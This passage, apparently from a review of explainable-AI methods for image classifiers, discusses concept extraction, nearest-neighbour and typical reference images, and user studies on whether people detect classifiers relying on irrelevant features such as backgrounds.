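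Failing the test may be more informative. The crops for "Alaskan malamute", a sled dog, showed noses, eyes and ears, and were almost indistinguishable from those for "Siberian husky". The robust network gave the combined malamute picture a probability of 0.14 for "malamute" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog". The crops explained why the network classified the image as a dog, but not why it classified it as a malamute rather than a similar breed.

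### Extracting the concepts that separate two classes

To contrast two classes, Herdt and Otero Baguer replace the contributions in the second step with a small linear classifier. They train it to distinguish activations that were important for one class from those that were important for the other. For the activations x at each grid position, it computes z = w · x + b, and the method then replaces x with

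x′ = max(z, 0) · x.

The activations double if z is 2 and become zero if it is −1. This leaves only positions that favour the first class, which the factorisation turns into six new concepts.

For the malamute, the new crops showed dogs' feet on grass, grass alone and what looked like the tops of human heads. The classifier now gave the combined picture a probability of 0.50 for "malamute". Neither grass nor people had appeared in the separate explanation, and neither should help distinguish two breeds of dog.

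The researchers tested whether the network relied on people, as suspected, by pasting a picture of a person into 60 images that it had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, while that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch in the same place changed these averages only to 0.342 and 0.189, so covering part of the image does not explain the effect. However, the person came from an image that the network had classified as a malamute, so the pasted picture may have included other evidence for "malamute". Pasting in several people from unrelated photographs would be a better test.

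Another result suggests that the linear classifier's direction can separate two classes without being enough to change the network's prediction from one to the other. If the direction controlled the choice, moving the activations of husky images along it should make the network predict malamute. The researchers tried this with random pairs of classes, using the best of ten step sizes. The prediction switched to the intended class, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 79.5% of the pairs in the robust network but only 34.3% in the ordinary ResNet-50.

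### PCNN: one neighbour from each probable class

The main evidence on how rival examples affect people comes from PCNN (Probable-Class Nearest Neighbors), a method that doesn't use concepts. PCNN shows the nearest training image from each of the classes the classifier ranks as most probable. For the flamingo, the viewer might see the closest flamingo, heron and spoonbill side by side.

Nguyen and colleagues also use these neighbours to correct the classifier. They train a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two images belong to the same class. Its training pairs include images from different classes that are hard for the classifier to tell apart, since random pairs would be too easy. For each of the ten most probable classes, the method multiplies the classifier's confidence by the comparator's score for the input and that class's neighbour.

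| Class | Classifier's confidence | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| flamingo | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| heron | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The classifier alone would choose "flamingo", but "heron" has the higher product. In a real case, the classifier gave "pine warbler" 48% and "yellow-throated vireo" 49%. The comparator scored them 1.00 and 0.00, which corrected the mistake.

This raised the accuracy of the best bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%, and that of weaker ones by up to 11.78 percentage points. For dog breeds, accuracy rose by at most 1.04 points. Ranking the classes by the comparator's score alone was less accurate than ranking them by the product, and for dogs it was less accurate than the original classifier.

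The researchers also ranked the probable bird classes by the cosine similarity of the classifier's own embeddings. Accuracy was only 60.20%, compared with 87.72% for the comparator's scores alone. The nearest neighbours from rival species are thus almost equally close in the classifier's embedding space, and distinguishing them requires a separately trained network whose scores come without explanations.

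### Over-reliance in the PCNN study

Nguyen and colleagues asked 60 lay volunteers from their university whether a predicted bird species was correct. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species. An appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but the number of answers fits 33 and 27. Each person judged 30 predictions from a pool in which half were wrong.

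| | Five neighbours from the predicted class | One neighbour from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw only the predicted species did little better than guessing, because they accepted almost every prediction. Examples from rival classes more than doubled the share of wrong predictions they rejected, a rise of 27 points, but lowered their acceptance of correct ones by 11 points. Greater suspicion of every prediction would have changed both rates by about the same amount, so the images did help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

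The overall gain depends on the study's unusually high share of classifier errors. The classifier's actual accuracy is 88.59%. At that accuracy, if people accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the study, they would be about 83% accurate with examples from the predicted species and 76% with rival examples. Rival examples would improve overall accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than about 29% of the time. They might still be worth showing where missing an error is much worse than a false alarm, or for predictions made with low confidence.

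It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the pictures. A group that saw only the names of the four rival species, or a warning that similar birds exist, would have helped to settle this.

PCNN first appeared in 2023 and its classifiers are now dated, but the problem of over-reliance does not depend on a particular network. Later experiments have varied the choice of examples and how an explanation presents the alternative.

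### Typical examples instead of similar ones

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, the examples still come only from the predicted class, but the method chooses them for being typical. The researchers used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their participants were unlikely to know. The method has three main steps:

1. Find the image regions that are most important for each class, using two existing methods (LIME for single images and SAGE for the class as a whole).
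2. Build a template for the class by taking the median of every pixel across its training images.
3. Show the three training images of the predicted class that differ least from the template in the important regions.

The difference is

L = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where N is the training image, P the template and Mᵢ a mask that keeps one important region and sets everything else to zero. The input image does not appear in this formula. Unless an earlier search narrows the candidates, every digit that the model reads as a "4" would therefore get the same three examples, which makes them closer to a class-level reference than to nearest neighbours.

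In the user study, 98 people judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. One group saw these typical examples and the other saw ordinary neighbours from the predicted class. On a five-point scale of correctness, the first group rated wrong predictions at 2.49 on average and the second at 2.83. The two groups rated correct predictions almost identically, at 4.33 and 4.35. The first group also judged more predictions correctly (70% compared with 65%) and needed less time for each (12.9 seconds compared with 15.7). The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the explanations.

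These results suggest that the class of the examples is only part of the problem in the PCNN study. A nearest-neighbour search picks the example most like the input, so when a badly written "6" is misread as a "4", it finds the most "6"-like "4", which hides the mismatch that a typical "4" would reveal. The improvement was modest, but it came without the clear loss on correct predictions seen with the rival examples in PCNN.

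The study's findings on digits may not carry over to photographs. The digits were clean and centred, so their median still looks like a digit, but the median of a thousand flamingo photographs would be a pinkish blur. One could choose typical photographs by their embeddings or concepts instead, but the study did not test this.

### Whose rival to show

PCNN takes its rivals from the classifier's ranking, which may not include the class the viewer has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop et al., 2024) instead contrasts the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably have given. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to make such decisions on their own more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, with no loss of accuracy. This supports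 choosing rivals based on what the viewer is likely to think, although the experiment did not test reference images.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for skin cancer images that lets the user choose a possible diagnosis, then shows which concepts in the image count for and against it. An image display could offer the same choice. A viewer who suspects that the flamingo is a heron could ask to see the nearest heron example, even if the classifier had ranked "heron" twentieth.

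## The railway safety experiment: how people judge reference images

Reference images are useful only if viewers notice what the images have in common, infer that the model uses that feature, and correctly judge whether it should. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with a simulated classifier that labelled pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous.

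### Keeping or varying four features

Fifty-nine people without expertise in railways or AI each judged 128 decisions. For each one, they first saw a photograph with the classifier's decision and stated whether they thought the decision was correct. They then saw five reference images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. An instruction video had explained that the references were dataset images that activate the model in a similar way.

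Each set of five references kept or varied each of four features of the photograph: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing, what they were doing, and the background. All five references matched the photograph on a feature that was kept, but only two or three matched on one that was varied. Distance, direction and action are relevant to danger. The background was irrelevant here because all the pictures came from a railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

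The references that Müller and Klausing call concept images show whole scenes and match one particular photograph. They therefore resemble nearest neighbours more than concept exemplars, which usually stay the same for every photograph.

| Feature | Rating if kept | Rating if varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
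| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

Participants preferred references that kept the relevant features, and distance mattered most. The average background ratings could have hidden two groups with opposite preferences, so the researchers also looked at each person's ratings. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred repeated backgrounds, and only 5 preferred varied ones.

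Müller and Klausing think it is correct to prefer references with varied backgrounds, because a model should not need a particular background to recognise danger. The instruction video had warned participants that references too similar to the photograph raise doubts about whether the model would work on other images.

### What a repeated background implies

Suppose a picture shows a man beside the tracks with a red shed behind him, and the classifier labels it dangerous. If all five references show the same shed, the model probably uses it. If the model ignored the shed, the references would show people in similar positions in front of various backgrounds. This inference was always valid in the experiment because the researchers built the references by this rule.

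With a real classifier, how strongly a repeated shed suggests that the model uses it depends on the image collection. If one picture in ten shows the shed and the model ignores it, the chance that all five references show it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If nine pictures in ten show it, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the repetition is very weak evidence that the model uses the shed. These figures assume that the shed is unrelated to the features the model does use. If everyone close to the tracks stood in front of the shed, a model that relied only on distance from the tracks would also return five pictures of it. A repeated background is therefore a reason to test the model, for example by replacing the background and checking whether the decision changes.

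But a repeated background also makes the references look like a better match. If one set shows five people close to the tracks in front of the shed, and another shows five people equally close at different places, the first looks more like the photograph, but the second is better evidence that the model can recognise danger elsewhere. When the references preserved distance, direction and action, participants rated sets with repeated and varied backgrounds about equally.

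This is a particular problem for nearest neighbours, because they can resemble the input in features irrelevant to the decision. The closest match may therefore reassure a viewer by sharing the feature that should have caused concern.

### Repeated backgrounds when other features vary

A repeated background is more worrying when the relevant features vary, because the model may then be using the background instead. But participants gave higher ratings to references with a repeated background when distance varied, and the background made no difference when distance stayed the same. Müller and Klausing conclude that participants were indifferent to a model that uses irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones, and even rewarded one that uses irrelevant features as a shortcut.

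The claim about shortcuts seems somewhat too strong. The preference for repeated backgrounds was significant in only two of the eight combinations of the other features, and in both the action stayed the same. When distance, direction and action all varied, so that a repeated background was the clearest sign of a shortcut, participants had no significant preference. The analysis also covered 31 main effects and interactions, and the three reported interactions that involve the background had p-values between 0.014 and 0.046, so some of them may be due to chance. However, participants never rated a set significantly higher because its backgrounds varied.

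The researchers suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged only whether the features that matter for danger were right, rather than what the model represents. They may also have wanted at least something to match when the distance was wrong. Or they may have treated the references like an explanation from a person, who might keep irrelevant details constant to make a relevant difference stand out. The ratings do not show which of these is true.

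The contrast between repeated and varied backgrounds may also have been weaker than it sounds, because even in the varied sets, two or three of the five references had the same background as the photograph. If the collection contained many different backgrounds, one would expect fewer matches from a model that ignores them. A participant could reasonably have suspected the model of relying on the background in both cases, though this would not explain a preference for the repeated background.

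### The preceding study of 2025

The railway experiment followed up a smaller one by Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (XAI stands for explainable AI). In the earlier study, 33 people rated 60 decisions of a simulated danger classifier, each shown with five image snippets that Müller had selected by hand.

| References | Relation to the tracks | Action | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
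| Precise | same as in the photograph | same | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | same | the same wrong action in all five | 56.6 |
| Generalised | same | varied | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | varied | same | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | none | varied | 31.9 |

If the photograph shows a person walking on the tracks, generalised references would show people doing different things there, which suggests that the model has learned the broader concept of being on the tracks. Wrong-action references would all show people standing on the tracks, which suggests that the model misidentifies the action. Participants rated the generalised references lower than the precise ones and about the same as the wrong-action ones. Müller had expected them to rate the generalised references as highly as the precise ones and higher than the wrong-action ones.

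One could defend the participants, because a person's action may well affect how dangerous a situation is. The later experiment therefore added a clearly irrelevant background.

The 2025 study provides some evidence on whether people notice what a set of references has in common, which the later study did not measure. Participants described in a word or short phrase what the AI had seen. The irrelevant references shared only a surface feature, such as red clothing or an umbrella, but just 41.9% of the descriptions of these sets mentioned any surface feature. Some participants wrote "person" or "man". The figure probably understates what participants noticed, because people may leave things out when they have to be brief. Still, a viewer who sees five people in red coats and concludes that the model detects people has missed that it may be responding to the red clothing.

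When participants explained their ratings, some complained that the references were too imprecise or too different from one another, but nobody complained that they were too precise. Müller suggests that participants may have thought the AI's task was to find the most similar images, so any variation would look like a failure.

The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. When they agreed with a "dangerous" classification, they gave the classifier 90.8 points with precise references and 44.3 with irrelevant ones. When they disagreed, they gave it only 40.7 points even with precise references. This makes sense as a judgement of the AI's overall performance, and the instructions allowed participants to consider the decision. But a shortcut often leads to correct decisions on familiar images, so a viewer who gives a model credit for being right may overlook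 evidence that it relied on a shortcut.

### Limits of the two experiments

Neither study used a real classifier or explanation method. This gave the researchers exact control over the references, but real ones would be less tidy. In the 2026 experiment, a repeated background was the same scene each time. Müller and Klausing point out that with a real model, the references might instead all come from rural areas or show sunny weather, which is much harder to notice. The experiment may therefore overestimate how well viewers notice what references have in common.

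The participants were lay people, so the results are weak evidence of how experts would do. Train drivers pay attention to actions and body language that novices ignore, and someone who trains classifiers would probably be more suspicious of a repeated background.

The experiments also had no condition without references, so they show how people respond to different references, but not whether any of them led to better judgements than the photograph and the decision alone. A general rating cannot distinguish people who failed to see that the model used the background from those who saw it and did not mind. It might be more informative to ask participants what the model would decide about a person on the tracks at an unfamiliar place. Someone who understood that the model relied on the shed would expect it to miss the danger.

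### Studies in which people did find a bias

Müller and Klausing cite several earlier studies as evidence that concept-based explanations can help people detect biases. They argue that biases were easier to detect in those studies because the biased feature could be isolated in a small patch, such as a watermark. In the railway pictures, the viewer had to compare whole scenes that contained several features. Their explanation is plausible, but the earlier evidence is also weaker than they suggest. For instance, participants in Achtibat and colleagues' experiment with black borders knew beforehand which artefact to look for.

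Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on an artefact the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts but not the other.

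Participants saw a heatmap, a concept explanation, a set of training images or no explanation. The concept explanation was TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept defined with example images. The training images were those estimated to have influenced the model's result for the input most, so they served as reference examples. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

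| Explanation | Unbiased model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Unbiased model, warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who received the warning and saw TCAV rejected the biased model. Without the warning, TCAV and the heatmap seem to have made people somewhat more cautious about it, but not enough to reject it. The training images did not help people in either group tell the two models apart. This last result fits the railway findings quite well, although medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure and influential images need not be the nearest neighbours.

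TCAV also makes the viewer's task much easier than a set of images does, because it gives a score for a named artefact, and someone who knows about the artefact only has to read the score. But TCAV can reveal only biases that somebody has thought to test. In separate computer tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that it detected reliance on a text tag or a striped pattern when they tested for these, but had difficulty with a blurred background. Extracted concepts don't require anyone to guess the bias first, so TCAV's results do not settle how well they would work.

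*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may reveal unknown biases, and proposes a way to compare methods on this task. Such a measure can show whether an explanation carries information about a bias, but not whether a person would notice it. The railway experiment suggests that what an explanation contains and what people notice in it can differ considerably.

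Müller and Klausing also cite *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which tested heatmaps rather than concept explanations in experiments with 1,150 participants in total. CRAFT's developers later used the benchmark from these experiments to test their crops. On the husky and wolf task, where the classifier relied on the background, three of the six heatmap methods significantly improved people's predictions of the classifier's decisions.

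Under some conditions, people can therefore detect that a classifier relies on the background. A heatmap that marks the snow but not the animal separates the background from the object, while the railway references always showed both together. The task also required participants to work out a rule and apply it, which a general rating does not. It is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

Colin and colleagues also included a control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier's decisions. On the husky task, this group did slightly worse than people who saw no explanation. Extra pictures can therefore make people perform worse, which is why the missing control condition in the railway experiments matters.

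### How many concepts people can handle

A long list of concepts will not necessarily help if five images already present too many features to compare. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this with 125 people in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023). Participants saw a photograph of a scene and a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and marked those they could find. The interface then added up the weights of the marked concepts to give a score for each of four classes. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts, chosen from images that the model had assigned to that class.

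| Explanation | Concepts found | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the marked concepts gave the highest score to the class the model had chosen. The researchers used only images for which the correct concepts would have led to the right class, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People fell short of that by more than a third, entirely because the concepts they marked differed from the labels. An explanation that is accurate in theory can evidently still lead people to the wrong class.

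Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on participants' preferences. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The recognition task did not include 64 concepts, so it could not show a sudden decline beyond 32. With 32 concepts, people already missed more than two fifths of them, and longer lists did not improve the prediction. For most purposes, a list closer to 8 seems better.

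The practical limit is probably even lower for extracted concepts, because the concepts in this experiment had names and participants did not have to work out what each one meant from a set of crops.

### Letting viewers change the image

One way to reduce the load is to let people control what they see. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of bird classifications in the form of heatmaps, lists of named concepts and part prototypes. Each type had a static version and three interactive ones. A slider hid the less important parts of the explanation, an overlay linked the parts of the bird to their names, and menus let participants edit the bird and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

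Participants preferred the overlay to both the static version and the editing menus. Half of them found the menus overwhelming, perhaps because six menus with two options each allow 64 birds. But 20 of the 24 found editing useful for understanding how the model reached its predictions. In 61 of 72 trials with the menus, they usually changed one feature at a time and then changed it back, a sensible way to isolate its effect.

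Something similar could help with the railway pictures. Viewers could replace the shed behind the man and see whether the decision changed, instead of inferring from repetition that the model relies on the shed. They would still have to think of trying this, and Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe. Their study used prepared responses instead of a real model and reports preferences and impressions, so it does not show that editing leads to more accurate conclusions.

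### Comparisons between the designs

Panigrahi and colleagues compared the static and interactive versions, but did not compare heatmaps, concepts and prototypes with one another. The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of concepts and reference examples, with ten example images serving as a class-level reference. The concept groups did 3 to 5 percentage points better than the group with examples, but took longer. With standard deviations between 22 and 30 points and about 30 people per group, this difference could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group that saw both, so it cannot show whether adding examples to concepts helps.

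Other experiments vary only one part of the display. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) asked people to predict the decisions of a classifier that detects pictures of baseball, with or without seeing each image's four nearest neighbours. Chiaburu and colleagues compared showing concept-based neighbours with showing the predictions alone, and Nguyen and colleagues compared neighbours from one class with neighbours from several. These studies differ in their images, tasks and measures, so their results cannot be used to rank the designs.

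A limited search of the literature found no experiment that compares concepts alone, concepts with nearest neighbours and concepts with class-level references. Such an experiment would need to include both biased and unbiased classifiers. Otherwise, a display that made people distrust every model would seem good at revealing biases.
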